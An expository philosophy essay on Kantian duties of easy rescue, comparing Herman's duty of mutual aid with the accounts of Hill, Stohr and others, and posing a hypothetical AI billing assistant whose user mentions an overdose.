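# Duties of Easy Rescue and When an AI Assistant Must Help

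## What is a duty of easy rescue, and why is it a puzzle for beneficence?

A duty of easy rescue is a duty to save someone from death or serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice or risk. Karen Stohr's *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid* (2011) gives the example of a driver who, on the way to the theatre, passes a crashed car with an unconscious man inside. Stopping might make the driver miss the play, but without help the man might die. Almost everyone thinks the driver has to stop, and that a generous donation to a hospital the next morning would not make up for driving on.

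Most other help leaves more room for choice. The driver could have spent the evening at a soup kitchen, but hardly anyone would say she did wrong by buying a theatre ticket instead. She may choose whom to help, when, and (within some limits) how much. A theory of the duty to help others therefore has to explain why helping is usually a matter of choice and why it isn't at the crashed car.

The problem has mostly occupied followers of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), because Kant's ethics builds the freedom to choose into the duty to help. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they do, don't build in that freedom. In 1972 Peter Singer used the case of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by could easily save, to argue that we have very large duties to poor people all over the world. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman accepts that there is a duty of easy rescue but distrusts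 it as a starting point. Sticker (2019), in *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?*, quotes her warning of a "slippery slope" that ends with each person counting as "a warehouse of potentially distributable skills and possessions". So a Kantian wants the driver's duty to be strict without making every unmet need in the world equally strict.

### Perfect and imperfect duties

Beneficence is the duty to promote other people's happiness by helping them with their permissible ends, meaning whatever they are trying to do or get that is not itself wrong. Kant classes it as an imperfect or "wide" duty. Perfect duties, such as repaying a loan or not stealing, require or forbid particular actions. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leaves open which actions will serve it. Everyone must still adopt the end, as Saunders, Slater and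 Sticker (2024) stress in *Kant and Overdemandingness I*.

Kant derives both kinds of duty from one test. A person takes her maxim, the principle on which she proposes to act, and asks whether she could will it as a law for everybody. Some maxims fail because she cannot even conceive of everyone acting on them while her own plan succeeds. If everyone felt entitled to make lying promises, nobody would believe a promise, and the liar would gain nothing by making one. Perfect duties rule out maxims of this sort. The maxim of never helping anyone in need fails for a different reason. A world in which everyone acts on it is conceivable, but no one can rationally want to live there, since she may one day be in mortal danger herself. The duty of beneficence comes from rejecting this maxim.

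That derivation rules out a policy of *never* helping, but it does not specify which policy a person should adopt instead. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, points out that few people who pass up a chance to help have adopted a policy of never helping. The driver who goes on to the theatre, for example, may volunteer every weekend.

Perfect duties also differ from imperfect ones in their connection with rights. A lender has a right to her money, but no particular person has a right to someone else's beneficence. Hope (2022) argues for this in *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* with a case in which Sean, Vaughn and Bjorn are stranded on separate rocks as the tide rises, and a rescuer has time to reach only two of them. If she saves Sean and Vaughn, she does everything that morality requires and does Bjorn no wrong, so Bjorn cannot have had a right to rescue. Sean and Vaughn had no such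 right either, since nothing distinguishes them from Bjorn. The argument assumes that people are wronged whenever their rights go unmet, which a defender of rights to rescue could deny. But a Kantian who accepts the argument cannot give the most obvious explanation of the driver's duty, that the unconscious man has a right to her help.

### Three kinds of latitude

Latitude (Kant's *Spielraum*) is the freedom an imperfect duty gives us to choose when, how and how much to act. Kant discusses it mainly in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), which scholars cite by volume and page of the standard German edition. He writes that the moral law cannot fix precisely "in what way one is to act and how much one is to do" for an end that is also a duty (6:390). He later writes that the duty to give up some of one's own welfare for others has "a latitude for doing more or less" (6:393).

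These remarks run together several freedoms that Thomas Hill, in *Dignity and Practical Reason* (1992), takes apart. He distinguishes:

- room to judge whether a principle applies to the situation at all (is the man in the car unconscious, or has he pulled over to sleep?);
- freedom to choose the means, once it is clear that the principle applies (the driver can give first aid, phone for an ambulance or flag down another car);
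- freedom to choose whether to act on the principle on this occasion. In Hill's words, which Saunders and colleagues quote, the agent may choose "to do x or not on a given occasion, as one pleases", provided that she is ready to do acts of that sort on other occasions.

Perfect duties also leave room for judgement and a choice of means. Dunn (2026), in *Judgment, Latitude, and Kant's Distinction between Perfect and Imperfect Duties*, argues that every duty, perfect or imperfect, calls for judgement about whether a particular act falls under the rule. Someone who has half-agreed to something, for example, must work out whether she made a promise. On the choice of means, Galvin discusses a $5 debt, which the debtor can pay in cash, by cheque or through a payment app, but not with a single dollar bill. Portmore (2023), in *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties*, makes the same point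 with a duty to attend an event at a certain time, which one can fulfil in a black dress or a red one, smiling or frowning. But the debtor may not skip this debt because she settled another last week. On Hill's reading, beneficence does allow something very like that, and wide duties differ from perfect ones in leaving us free to choose the occasions on which we act.

Dunn would add that a perfect duty specifies the kind of act to perform, such as repaying, while beneficence specifies only an end, so the helper has to choose a kind of act before she can choose a particular one. That seems right, but it changes little for the driver. Her freedom to choose between kinds of help would excuse her only if it let her help someone else in some other way instead of stopping now, which is again freedom to choose the occasion.

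Right after the remark at 6:390, Kant adds that a wide duty gives no permission to make exceptions to the maxim, only "permission to limit one maxim of duty by another". So-called rigorists, among them Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld, conclude that a person may pass up a chance to help only when another duty stands in the way. Galvin, who sides with Hill, reads the sentence as an illustration of how someone can remain committed to a duty while not acting on it. He also cites Kant's earlier definition of a perfect duty as one that allows "no exception in the interest of inclination", which would be an odd way to pick out perfect duties if imperfect ones allowed no such exceptions either. And he objects that, for people in rich countries at least, there is nearly always something useful to do for somebody, so rigorism would leave very little time for anything else. Rigorists can reply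 that moral grounds, including an indirect duty to promote one's own happiness, themselves limit how much a person must do for others, a view that Wilson (2017) attributes to both Timmermann and Herman in *Balancing commitments*.

Scholars have not settled this dispute, and settling it would not by itself explain why the night of the crash is so different for the driver from an ordinary evening. If Hill is right, she may apparently drive on, so long as she helps often enough elsewhere. If the rigorists are right, she may not drive on just for the pleasure of the play, but then it is hard to see how she could go to the theatre on any other night when she might have been useful to someone. If her own happiness is a moral reason to go, it is also a reason on the night of the crash.

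### The puzzle

Stohr describes the difficulty as a conflict between common sense and Kant. According to common sense, helping someone is sometimes obligatory. Kant makes beneficence a wide duty, which implies latitude over which beneficent acts to perform. To see the conflict in the driver's case, suppose that she did not cause the crash, never promised the man anything and has no job, such as a paramedic's, that obliges her to help. No perfect duty then applies, so if any duty requires her to stop, it must be beneficence. But beneficence prescribes no particular act. It seems to follow that nothing requires her to stop, although she plainly must. On the common-sense view, she is under a strict requirement, a duty to do a particular act now that she cannot meet by helping someone else or helping at another time.

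Kant's account of failing in a wide duty makes the puzzle harder. He writes that such a failure is in itself "mere deficiency in moral worth", and that it becomes a vice only when the person makes it her principle not to comply. A driver who gives generously to charity and stops for stranded motorists on other evenings does not seem to have such a principle. Taken literally, Kant's account would then imply that she showed a lack of virtue on this one occasion, whereas most people would say that she did something badly wrong.

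Brad Hooker raises two objections of this kind in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), in a passage that Sticker discusses. The first involves two strangers who need help, one of whom has the greater need and would gain much more from it. If imperfect duties leave the choice of recipient open, the helper may pick either, but Hooker thinks that, other things being equal, she ought to help the needier one. The second involves someone who saved a life this morning and can now save another without any sacrifice. Hooker denies that it is up to her whether to save the second person ("Surely not!").

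Hooker aimed the example of the second life at Hill's reading, and it counts against that reading because it is the clearest case of a person using past help to excuse herself from helping now. A rigorist can answer it easily, because no other duty competes with the second rescue. The example of the two strangers is harder for a rigorist to answer. Saunders and colleagues quote a rigorist principle from Peter Atterton, which holds that anyone who can do an act that beneficence prescribes ought to do it, unless she does some other act that a duty prescribes. Helping the less needy stranger satisfies that principle.

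Hooker's second-life example is persuasive partly because of the words "at no cost". Portmore adapts a case in which hundreds of shallow ponds lie near a person's home and workplace, each with a child drowning in it. Every rescue costs her $200, and as soon as one child drowns or reaches safety, another takes its place. Portmore calls a lone drowning child a "golden opportunity", which a person committed to helping those in need cannot let pass. On this view, any one child among the hundreds is only a "favorable" opportunity, and her duty is to take enough of these. Many readers will find that less certain than the verdict on the single pond, but it suggests that past rescues may begin to count when rescues are frequent and expensive, unlike the second rescue in Hooker's example.

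Sticker's own case removes self-interest as a motive. A woman strongly committed to morality comes upon a drowning child and plays the child a funeral dirge to practise her violin. Sticker stipulates that she does not enjoy playing, and in Kant's system developing one's talents is an imperfect duty, just as beneficence is. In a companion case, the agent hurries past the child so as not to be late for a friend who needs help moving a piano into a third-floor apartment. He has not promised to come, and he would rather stay at home and watch Netflix. Both agents leave a child to drown in order to do something that an imperfect duty recommends, not for their own pleasure.

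These two cases are a problem for rigorists as much as for Hill. If selfishness were the only fault in passing by, it would be enough to forbid exceptions in favour of inclination, but the violinist makes no such exception. Her mistake is that she ranks the things duty recommends in the wrong order. Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties does not supply the right order on its own, because saving the child, practising the violin and carrying the piano all fall under imperfect duty. Herman puts rescue under a separate and stricter duty. Stohr and Sticker look for the strictness within beneficence, and Sticker finds it in the special place Kant gives to distress (*Noth*), his word for serious need. An emergency is the immediate kind of distress.

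### A case with an AI assistant

Many businesses now answer their customers through an assistant, a conversational AI system that may also act through software tools. Suppose a customer, the user, writes to a subscription service's billing assistant to ask about a refund and mentions in the same message that they have just taken a dangerous overdose. The operator is the subscription business, which built the billing service and instructed the assistant to handle payments and refunds and politely decline everything else. The developer is a different company, which trained the underlying AI model and supplies it to many operators.

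The assistant can look up the user's payments, issue a refund and reply in writing. During working hours it can also pass the conversation to the operator's staff. It cannot telephone anyone, and its only clue to the user's current location is a billing address that may be years out of date.

The assistant could put the refund aside and urge the user to call the emergency services at once. That would take a few seconds, which is about as easy as help can be. The assistant could also simply do its job and return the money promptly. That would serve one of the user's permissible ends, as beneficence ordinarily does, and would be the same sort of help as carrying the piano. The assistant's situation differs from the driver's because she can see the man in the car, while the assistant has only a sentence in a chat window to go on. It is also an open question whether an AI system can have duties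 at all. The operator's instructions contain nothing about emergencies.

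## How does Herman make some help strictly required?

Barbara Herman solves the puzzle by dividing help between two duties. In "Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons", first published in the journal *Ethics* in 1984, she argues that we have a strict duty, which she calls mutual aid, to meet one another's true needs. A person's true needs are what she must have to go on living and acting as a rational agent. Helping her with anything else she wants is kindness, and the helper may choose when to be kind. On this account, the driver has to stop because the man in the crashed car needs help to survive, while the driver only wants to see a play.

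### The argument for mutual aid

Herman begins with the passage of the *Groundwork* (4:423) in which Kant rejects the maxim of never helping anyone. Schopenhauer, and in his own way Sidgwick, took Kant to be appealing to self-interest, so that you should help other people because otherwise they won't help you when you are in trouble. Herman thinks this reading is wrong, but *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012), part of a two-part blog commentary on her essay, observes that she doesn't consider it a crude mistake.

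Her objection is that self-interest gives different people different advice. Someone who is rich, healthy and fond of risk might reasonably bet that she will never need a stranger's help, and decide that a world in which nobody helped anybody would save her a good deal of trouble. If Kant's argument were about such bets, the duty would bind cautious people and let bold ones off. Herman thinks that John Rawls's version, in which people assess the maxim without knowing their own circumstances, has the same weakness, since all it does is make everyone cautious. (The blogger thinks she misreads Rawls's lectures on Kant here.)

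Herman asks instead what an agent can consistently will. Whoever wills an end must also will the means to it, and Herman sorts means into three kinds: a person's own powers, objects, and the services of other people. Human powers have limits, so anyone may have an end they can reach only through other people's services. Someone who wills a world without help gives up those services for good, and she can do that consistently only if she is ready to abandon any end that turns out to depend on them.

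Herman then imagines someone ready to do that, a "negative Stoic" who values his independence above everything and drops any goal he cannot reach alone. She points out that he must keep ranking independence first whatever happens, and that he does not fully control whether he can. He may one day need help to resist a temptation, and his policy would then defeat itself. The blogger doubts that this settles the matter, and a stubborn enough Stoic might never face such a temptation.

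Herman's better reply is that even the Stoic cannot give up every end. To pursue anything, including independence, he must stay alive and able to think and choose. True needs are the needs that must be met for this, and human beings cannot always meet them alone. So no one can rationally will a world in which true needs go unmet, whatever their odds of needing rescue. Even a lucky woman who will never need rescue cannot will such a world, because she is still the kind of being that depends on others.

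In the last step of the argument, as Stohr reconstructs it, someone who must will that others provide for her true needs cannot also will that she ignore theirs. If she refuses to meet another person's true need when her own are safe, she rejects that person's standing as a member of the moral community, which for Herman is a community of beings who depend on one another. Because the duty rests on respect for rational agency, Herman does not treat it as one form of generosity among others.

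Herman agrees that mutual aid is a general policy and does not itself specify particular acts. Kant's own derivation went no further than ruling out a policy of never helping. Herman makes some help strictly required by limiting the reasons that can justify not helping. Adopting the policy means treating every true need one meets as a claim, a reason to help that only certain competing considerations can defeat. When no such consideration is present, the policy requires one to help.

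A claim in this sense is weaker than a right. In Hope's case, the rescuer has no time to reach Bjorn. On Herman's account, he still had a valid claim, and the rescuer honours it, in a sense, by recognising that his need counted and that she would have met it if she could. She has not wronged him. Hope's argument rules out saying that the driver must stop because the unconscious man has a right to her help, but Herman can explain why she must stop without appealing to such a right.

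Herman's argument starts from dependence, so it does not apply to every possible rational being. She accepts that Kant's moral law could apply to agents who had no duty of mutual aid because they did not depend on one another. This leaves it unclear what a rescuer with no needs would owe. The blogger finds this exception surprising in a theory of duties for rational beings as such. But Herman distinguishes the foundation of morality, from which Kant excludes facts about human nature, from its content, which can depend on those facts.

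Herman also considers the objection that her argument would make morality demand sacrifices all the time. If nobody can will a world without help, perhaps nobody can will a world in which people help only when it involves no sacrifice. She replies that a person in trouble needs something specific, such as a rope or an operation, rather than a sacrifice as such, and how much anyone must give up to provide it depends on circumstances. So a policy of helping only without sacrifice does not contradict the will in the way that a policy of never helping does. This reply is hard to reconcile with her rules on excuses if an ordinary loss, such as a missed play, counts as a sacrifice. Presumably she means something larger, like the loss of one's own true needs.

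### The flat tyre and the rules on excuses

Herman illustrates the line between the two duties with a motorist who needs help changing a tyre. On an ordinary day, a helpful person with nothing pressing to do will help, but driving past is permissible. If the motorist is on the way to hospital, or is elderly and cannot tolerate exposure to the bad weather, a life is in jeopardy or may become "gravely diminished", and helping is a duty. The work takes the same half-hour in each case. Herman says explicitly that the nature of the need, not the strenuousness of the act, makes helping strictly required.

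On this view, many good deeds are not duties. Herman still thinks kindness is more than an inclination, because it has its own moral structure, based on people's interests rather than the needs that ground mutual aid. Her view fits awkwardly with Kant's claim that we must all adopt the happiness of others as an end (6:387–8), since happiness covers far more than survival and the capacity to choose. Herman takes Kant to ask only that we contribute to meeting others' true needs. The blogger objects that Kant seems to ask for more, and the ordinary sense of his words supports this objection.

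The two duties differ most clearly in what counts as an excuse. Stohr quotes Herman's example of a person who passes by a serious request for aid with the thought "I helped someone yesterday". By making an excuse, he admits that somebody needs help and that his help would be useful. Herman says this person cannot really have adopted the maxim of mutual aid, even though he seems to accept helping someone, sometime. Past help does excuse a person from kindness, so someone who spent yesterday fixing a neighbour's car may spend today in the garden.

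Herman's rule about the helper's losses is more radical. A kind person deciding whether to help may weigh the interests she would have to give up, and in a grave case she may conclude that the other person's need outweighs them. Under the duty of mutual aid, a helper whose own true needs are safe does not weigh those interests at all. Herman writes, "The losses have no moral weight in such cases."

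These rules quickly settle several cases that trouble other Kantians. Hooker's rescuer, who saved a life this morning, cannot cite that as a reason to let the next person die. Sticker's violinist and piano-mover both have to stop what they are doing, because the drowning child has a true need, while the violinist would lose only some practice and the piano-mover would only keep a friend waiting. Neither Hill's reading of Kant nor the rigorist one gives these answers on its own. Herman reaches them by considering the need first, and then only a very short list of things that might count against helping.

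### Stohr's objections

Stohr thinks Herman reaches the right verdict about the driver, but that the account behind it requires help in some cases where helping is optional and fails to require it in others where it is compulsory.

One claim Stohr disputes is that the helper's losses have no weight. A parent who stops for the injured man might miss her daughter's first violin concert, or a ceremony in honour of her spouse. Stohr agrees that she must stop, but argues that she still loses something of moral significance, though it is nothing like a true need. One could reply for Herman that the concert has no bearing on whether to stop but still matters afterwards, when the parent owes her daughter an apology and perhaps a private performance. Herman's later writing supports this reading, since she says there that when duties conflict we have to consider what happens to the unmet one. But her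 1984 sentence is blunter than this reading, and she needed to say only that such losses never justify passing by.

Stohr also doubts that Herman can draw the boundary between needs and interests. Someone who pays for a child's schooling in a poor country may be meeting a true need, because without an education the child will be far less able to set and pursue her own ends, or may simply be doing something kind. Stohr accepts that basic literacy is a true need and advanced calculus isn't, but she thinks many cases in between are unclear. This vagueness is troubling because so much changes at the boundary, even though it leaves no doubt about the man in the car. A helper may refuse to meet a true need only for the sake of her own true needs, but she may decline to serve an interest because she helped yesterday or would rather not. A small difference in how badly someone needs help would then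 greatly change what others must give up.

Kant offers little help in separating true needs from other needs. He uses the phrase "true needs" in only two passages of his published works, and in the one that Stohr quotes (6:393) the needs are the giver's. They affect how much of her own welfare she must sacrifice, and Kant leaves each person to decide what they are in view of her own "sensibilities". Herman requires a standard that all human beings share, and she applies it to the person in trouble as well as to the helper. If each person decided what her own true needs were, a devoted theatregoer could say that missing the play affected hers. Herman's shared standard is more useful for cases of rescue, but she has to defend it on its merits, because Kant does not supply it.

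A case in which nobody's true needs are at stake also tests Herman's account. Fred is in a lift that stops at a floor where a group of elderly people are waiting. Unless he holds the button, some of them will have to take the next lift. If he can't be bothered to wait ten seconds, he acts quite badly, and Stohr thinks he had an obligation to hold the door. Herman's 1984 scheme puts this kind of help under kindness, which would seem to excuse Fred from holding the door if he held one yesterday.

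Herman's *The Moral Habitat* (2021) offers the most promising reply. According to Ameriks's (2022) review, she describes a class of actions that are "not impermissible" but "wrong nonetheless". Her example is a gift so extravagant that it puts pressure on the person who receives it. The giver breaks no rule and violates no right, but he still should not have given it. Fred's inaction could belong in the same class. Herman also discusses due care, a duty to act towards others with proper consideration, and Fred is inconsiderate when he watches the doors close on a group of pensioners.

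That would account for Fred, but it means giving up Herman's claim in the 1984 essay that how strenuous an act is does not affect whether a person must perform it. Fred's case is compelling because he has to do almost nothing. If he had to walk down six flights of stairs to spare the group the same short wait, hardly anyone would criticise him for staying where he was. So help can be required because it takes little effort, even when the need is slight, and an account that looks only at the need will miss such cases. Stohr goes on to explain both the lift and the car crash by the indifference that refusing to help would express.

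Stohr's most difficult case for Herman is a surgeon who could save lives among impoverished people in developing countries. The surgeon is independently wealthy and has no relatives who need her immediate attention. Stohr supposes that morality may well require her to go, and that she may also come home after a decent interval, say two weeks. Herman's view seems not to permit her return, because patients will still die without her, her own true needs are safe, and having already helped is no excuse. Herman could say that living one's own life among familiar people is itself a true need. But then the patients have that need too, as does everyone else, and most of the help anyone could give would become compulsory. Stohr thinks this might even be the right moral conclusion, though she doubts that Herman believes it.

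### Beneficence without the drowning child

Herman's later work suggests that Stohr is right about this. In "The Scope of Moral Requirement" (2001), reprinted in her book *Moral Literacy* (2007), she tries to show how a person can have serious duties to people in need all over the world and still have a life of their own. The warning about becoming a "warehouse" of skills and possessions comes from this essay, which Wilson describes in detail.

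Kant names two ends that everyone must adopt, the happiness of others and one's own perfection. Herman reads the second broadly. To be an effective moral agent, a person needs some material security, a chance to learn from her own experience, and reasonable contentment with her life, so her own happiness has a moral significance that it lacked in the 1984 rules on excuses. Her concern for others grows out of the same life, beginning with the people she lives with and cares about and extending outwards. Herman denies that abstract need is the only or even the main measure of what we owe.

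Herman agrees that we have an obligation of some kind to everyone in need, but she holds that the primary responsibility for people in distant countries lies with their own governments. When a government fails them, outsiders acquire a "secondary" obligation. This has to fit in with what outsiders already owe to themselves and their own communities, so the surgeon can apparently go home. Herman accepts that we may sometimes have to spend money on the higher needs of people close to us rather than the more basic needs of people far away.

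Wilson doubts that "fit" has to mean "come second". He imagines that you promise to support someone and then fail to, so the task falls to me. The fact that I inherited this obligation doesn't mean it ranks below every commitment I already had. That depends on how much is at stake for each person. He adds that if education is off limits for redistribution because effective agency requires it, as Herman argues, then strangers can make the same argument about their own basic needs. Herman claims that on her view we no longer have to weigh our own happiness against other people's. Wilson replies that we do, and that she has only moved the weighing inside morality. He seems right, since it is hard to see how else the surgeon could decide between two weeks and three.

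Herman (2014), in *Thinking About Imperfect Duties*, approaches the same problem through institutions. She writes that if morality leaves too much of the work of welfare to private individuals, this can be a sign of failure at the public level. On this view, the surgeon's endless queue of patients is evidence of a missing health system, which a single surgeon cannot remedy. Herman acknowledges that shifting the burden to institutions helps only if we can explain why it doesn't shift back to individuals when the institutions fail, but she sets that question aside.

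In the same draft, Herman argues that an imperfect duty allows latitude because the duty's object requires it, not to benefit the person who has the duty. Someone who wants to show gratitude, for instance, needs freedom to choose a fitting response, because a mechanical repayment would not be gratitude. Most defenders of latitude, including Hill, instead treat it as room for the helper to live her own life. If Herman's account holds for beneficence, latitude lets the driver choose the help that suits the injured man, but does not permit leaving him there.

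By this time, Ameriks reports, Herman also blamed misunderstandings of Kant on two habits, which she criticizes in *The Moral Habitat*. Philosophers start from cases such as meeting a drowning stranger, and they picture moral life as if it took place in an emergency room. In an emergency there is one victim and one thing to do, and the rescuer goes home afterwards. A theory modelled on such cases will treat every other need as another emergency, a result that Singer welcomes and Herman fears. Her objection is to starting theory from emergencies, so it doesn't excuse the driver. Ameriks agrees with her reading of Kant, but he remarks that the world now looks a good deal like "an overcrowded and underequipped emergency room". If so, the drowning stranger is a less misleading example than she thinks.

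In *The Challenges of Beneficence*, a lecture at Princeton, Herman (2019) proposed a duty of beneficence that focuses on a person's ends instead of their needs. She said in the abstract that this points to "three distinct duties to provide assistance, not one", but she did not name them there. She also said that the outcome may or may not be demanding, but that it will not interfere with our lives in an objectionable way. The change from needs to ends is smaller than it looks, because in 1984 she had already defined true needs by what a person must have in order to set and pursue ends at all. But it does alter the helper's task, because a helper who can see what a stranger needs will generally still have to ask what he is trying to do.

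### Talking with the person helped

Asking is the main theme of Herman's *Duty and Deontology* (2024). She argues that duties extend over time and cover the manner and motive of an action as well as its effect. She rejects the idea that a duty names an act and that the agent is finished once she has done it. One of her examples is a visit to the dentist. A silent dentist may drill as carefully, and cause as much pain, as one who says "this will hurt a little" and asks the patient to speak up if it hurts too much. But the dentist who talks gives the patient a say during the treatment, which no consent form signed at the start could do.

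Herman calls this kind of talk "colloquy" and thinks that helping often requires it. Even an expert who correctly judges what would be best should talk with the person she is helping and, where possible, share authority with them or hand it over. Herman's 2014 draft suggests why. Someone who helps me acts for me where I cannot act for myself, which puts me in an awkward position of dependence, however kind she is. If she also makes all the decisions, I depend on her more than my need requires. Herman gives the example of welfare offices that impose long waits and intrusive forms on the people they serve. They provide a real benefit, but in her view they still behave unacceptably.

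Herman makes an exception for emergencies, when one may have to act without consulting the person. She mentions medical alert bracelets and organ donor cards as devices that stand in for what people would have wanted to say. So the driver need not wait for the unconscious man to wake before calling an ambulance. The exception presumably lasts only as long as the reason for it, so once the man comes round, the driver should ask him whom to telephone and whether he has taken any medicine, and listen to any views he has about the hospital.

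Talking also matters when help ends. Herman imagines that she has helped someone today and reasonably does not want to give the same help tomorrow, although she could. The other person has no right or claim that she continue, but she should still raise the subject of her limits, and she might then help find someone to take over. In another example, she takes in a neighbour after a natural disaster. The stay should end once public services are running, and part of good hospitality is helping the guest prepare for that, for instance by replacing lost documents.

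This is Herman's best answer to Stohr's surgeon. The surgeon may leave after her two weeks, but she may not simply fail to turn up on the fifteenth day. She should tell the clinic in advance how long she can stay and do what she can to find a successor. This view is more attractive than saying that she may never leave or that she owes nothing after the first operation. But it is hard to reconcile with Herman's 1984 essay, in which having helped yesterday was no excuse when someone's true needs were at stake. Herman does not say how serious the need is in her example of stopping. If it is a matter of life and death, Herman has changed her mind; otherwise, the surgeon's problem remains.

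Herman no longer sorts helping into two separate duties either. She now thinks that a single duty can have strict "perfect elements" and more open-ended "imperfect elements", and that the stakes determine which applies. She eventually aims to do without the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties altogether. Her view eases the worry about a sharp boundary between needs and interests, since the demands of one duty can become stricter by degrees. It also avoids a problem that Stohr describes. On the traditional view, a perfect duty always outranks an imperfect one, however little it matters in the case at hand, so a person may not tell even a trivial lie to save a life. Herman sees no reason to assume such a ranking. She thinks an urgent imperfect element, such as protecting someone's privacy, can sometimes call for a lie or a broken promise.

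Rescue's place in this scheme is less clear. Herman works the scheme out for duties that concern the human body, where the strict elements are mainly restraints against injuring people or using their bodies as we use objects. Repair, health care and support rank lower, as ends that we have discretion about how to serve. A rescuer repairs and supports, so the case of the crashed car seems to fall in the discretionary part, and the urgency of the man's need would have to be the reason the driver must stop. But Herman does not say how urgent a need has to be before helping is strictly required. In 1984 she did have a rough test for distinguishing the motorist with time to spare from the one on the way to hospital.

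## Can a wide duty produce a strict requirement without a second duty?

Many Kantians who agree with Herman that the driver must stop at the crashed car see no need for a separate duty of mutual aid. They think beneficence can require the driver to stop, even though it is a wide duty and normally lets us choose our good deeds. They have to explain how it can do this without making all help compulsory.

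Stohr describes a case that tests such explanations well. The driver has already stopped today to help at three cars that had gone off the road. Now she is tired and hungry, and she sees a fourth. Stohr thinks that she still may not go straight home, and most people would agree. If she had never stopped for anyone, we could say that she had not adopted the happiness of others as an end. But she has acted on that end three times today, so this can't be why she must stop a fourth time.

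### Adopting the end

Thomas Hill reads Kant as leaving us free to choose when to help, so he seems to have the most trouble with the fourth car. But he allows exceptions. In "Meeting Needs and Doing Favors" (2002), which Stohr quotes, he imagines someone in dire straits who has only one permissible chance to escape a life of brain-numbing physical labour. Most people can put off a piano lesson or an evening class without failing in the duty to develop their talents, but Hill thinks this person may be strictly required to take her chance, because if she let it go, nobody could say she had seriously made developing her talents an end.

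The same reasoning applies to beneficence. Adopting an end takes more than approving of it, and some opportunities are so central to an end that passing them up in effect abandons it. The driver who leaves a dying man by the road to see a play has not made the happiness of others her end. She therefore violates the wide duty itself, and Hill does not need a second duty to explain what she did wrong.

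That is convincing for the first car but much less for the fourth. Hill's labourer has one chance in her life, so what she does with it shows what her ends are. But the driver has already stopped three times, which is good evidence that she has adopted the end. So Stohr finds Hill's account ill suited to explaining why we must help however often we have helped before. She adds that it also cannot explain why Fred must hold the lift doors, presumably because a ten-second wait is never central to anyone's happiness.

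Stohr does defend Hill against a cruder objection. Hill says that we must help "sometimes, to some extent". The philosopher David Cummiskey calls this account "anemic" and takes it to mean that we need not help very often. Stohr replies that Hill's formula only contrasts the duty to help with duties of the form "always do this", and that it leaves open how much help a truly committed person would give. But that reply does not settle what a truly committed driver would do at the fourth car.

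Hill has another argument that works better here. According to *Kant's Moral Theory as a Guide in Philanthropy* (Radovanović, 2022), Hill wrote in 2018 that refusing aid to people in distress is wrong "by direct appeal to the Categorical Imperative", Kant's supreme principle of morality. He relies on the version of the principle that requires us to treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means. Kant says that persons have dignity, a worth that has no equivalent, whereas the things we happen to want have only a price. Someone who lets another person starve to keep something trivial puts a thing with a price above a being with dignity. The driver would do the same by not stopping at the fourth car, because her earlier stops did not change the worth of the man's life or of her evening.

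Formosa and Sticker, in *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence* (2019), likewise note that Hill later restricted the freedom to choose occasions to the general duty of beneficence, and allowed that the Categorical Imperative may require help on particular occasions. This is an improvement, but it no longer derives the strict requirement from beneficence alone. It may also require too much, because a person who buys a theatre ticket chooses something with a price when the money might have saved someone from starving. Hill speaks of cases in which one can "easily" prevent the harm, but giving money away is easy too.

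Pinheiro Walla (2015), in *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness*, argues that latitude "shrinks away" when someone's need is great and helping takes little effort or sacrifice, so the agent has to help. She denies that this involves any "trumping relation" between perfect and imperfect duties. In her view, Kant's argument for promoting other people's happiness also justifies the space we need to pursue our own. But becoming worthy of happiness always takes priority over being happy, which may explain why a person cannot appeal to that space to justify leaving someone to die.

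If latitude depends only on the need and the effort, the three earlier stops should not restore it, and the driver must stop again. But Pinheiro Walla's reason for requiring help is that refusing it in such a case is incompatible with having adopted the end of others' happiness. In a phrase that Sticker quotes, some circumstances test "the sincerity of one's commitment". The driver can fairly answer that she has already proved hers three times today. Sticker agrees with Pinheiro Walla's verdict on rescue but thinks she leaves open why ignoring a person in great need is incompatible with the end, when declining to help a friend move her piano is not. Saying that latitude shrinks only in the first case restates the difference without explaining it.

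### Indifference

Stohr looks for the strict requirement in the helper's attitude. Kant recognises narrow duties of respect, which forbid contempt, arrogance, defamation and mockery. They allow no choice of occasion, so being polite to a colleague yesterday does not permit a man to mock her today. Stohr proposes that beneficence contains a narrow duty of the same kind alongside the wide one. On her view, we must help other people sometimes, but we must *never* be indifferent to them as beings who set their own ends, or aims. By indifference she means the attitude that someone's permissible ends are not worth factoring into one's plans at all.

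Usually we can avoid indifference without helping. If you want to see a concert, I don't have to queue in the rain for your ticket. I can wish you luck or lend you an umbrella. We owe a stranger who asks to be driven from Philadelphia to Las Vegas only a polite "no". Someone who gives generously to a good local programme for homeless people may refuse a homeless man spare change without being indifferent to him, since the programme could help him too. But in some cases we can avoid indifference only by helping, and in Stohr's view those are the cases in which we have to help.

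She offers a useful test for recognising them, which is whether a refusal could come with a sincere apology. If Fred is holding a baby in one arm and heavy packages in the other, he can say he is sorry he can't hold the lift doors, and the people outside will believe him. If his hands are free, the same words will sound sarcastic. Nor can anyone sincerely apologise for refusing to give CPR because they have plans for the evening. In both cases the sacrifice is tiny compared with the benefit to the other person, even though the benefit in the lift is only being spared a short wait. Stohr can therefore explain both the lift and the car crash without separating true needs from interests.

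The donor could say that he was helping the very man whose request he refused. But Stohr thinks the driver's earlier stops don't excuse her for driving past the fourth car, because they did nothing for the man in front of her now. As Stohr puts it, "I care about people in your circumstances" is not the same as "I care about you". She treats the surgeon similarly. With so many patients, none can reasonably expect this particular surgeon to operate on him, and her two weeks' work is her part of the response that all of them can expect. But suppose one patient is still in the waiting room when the surgeon is due to fly home. Stohr thinks the surgeon ought to fit in his operation if she possibly can, and perhaps even delay her flight, because he has brought his need to her. Turning away a person who asks for help can also humiliate him, whereas neglecting distant strangers normally doesn't.

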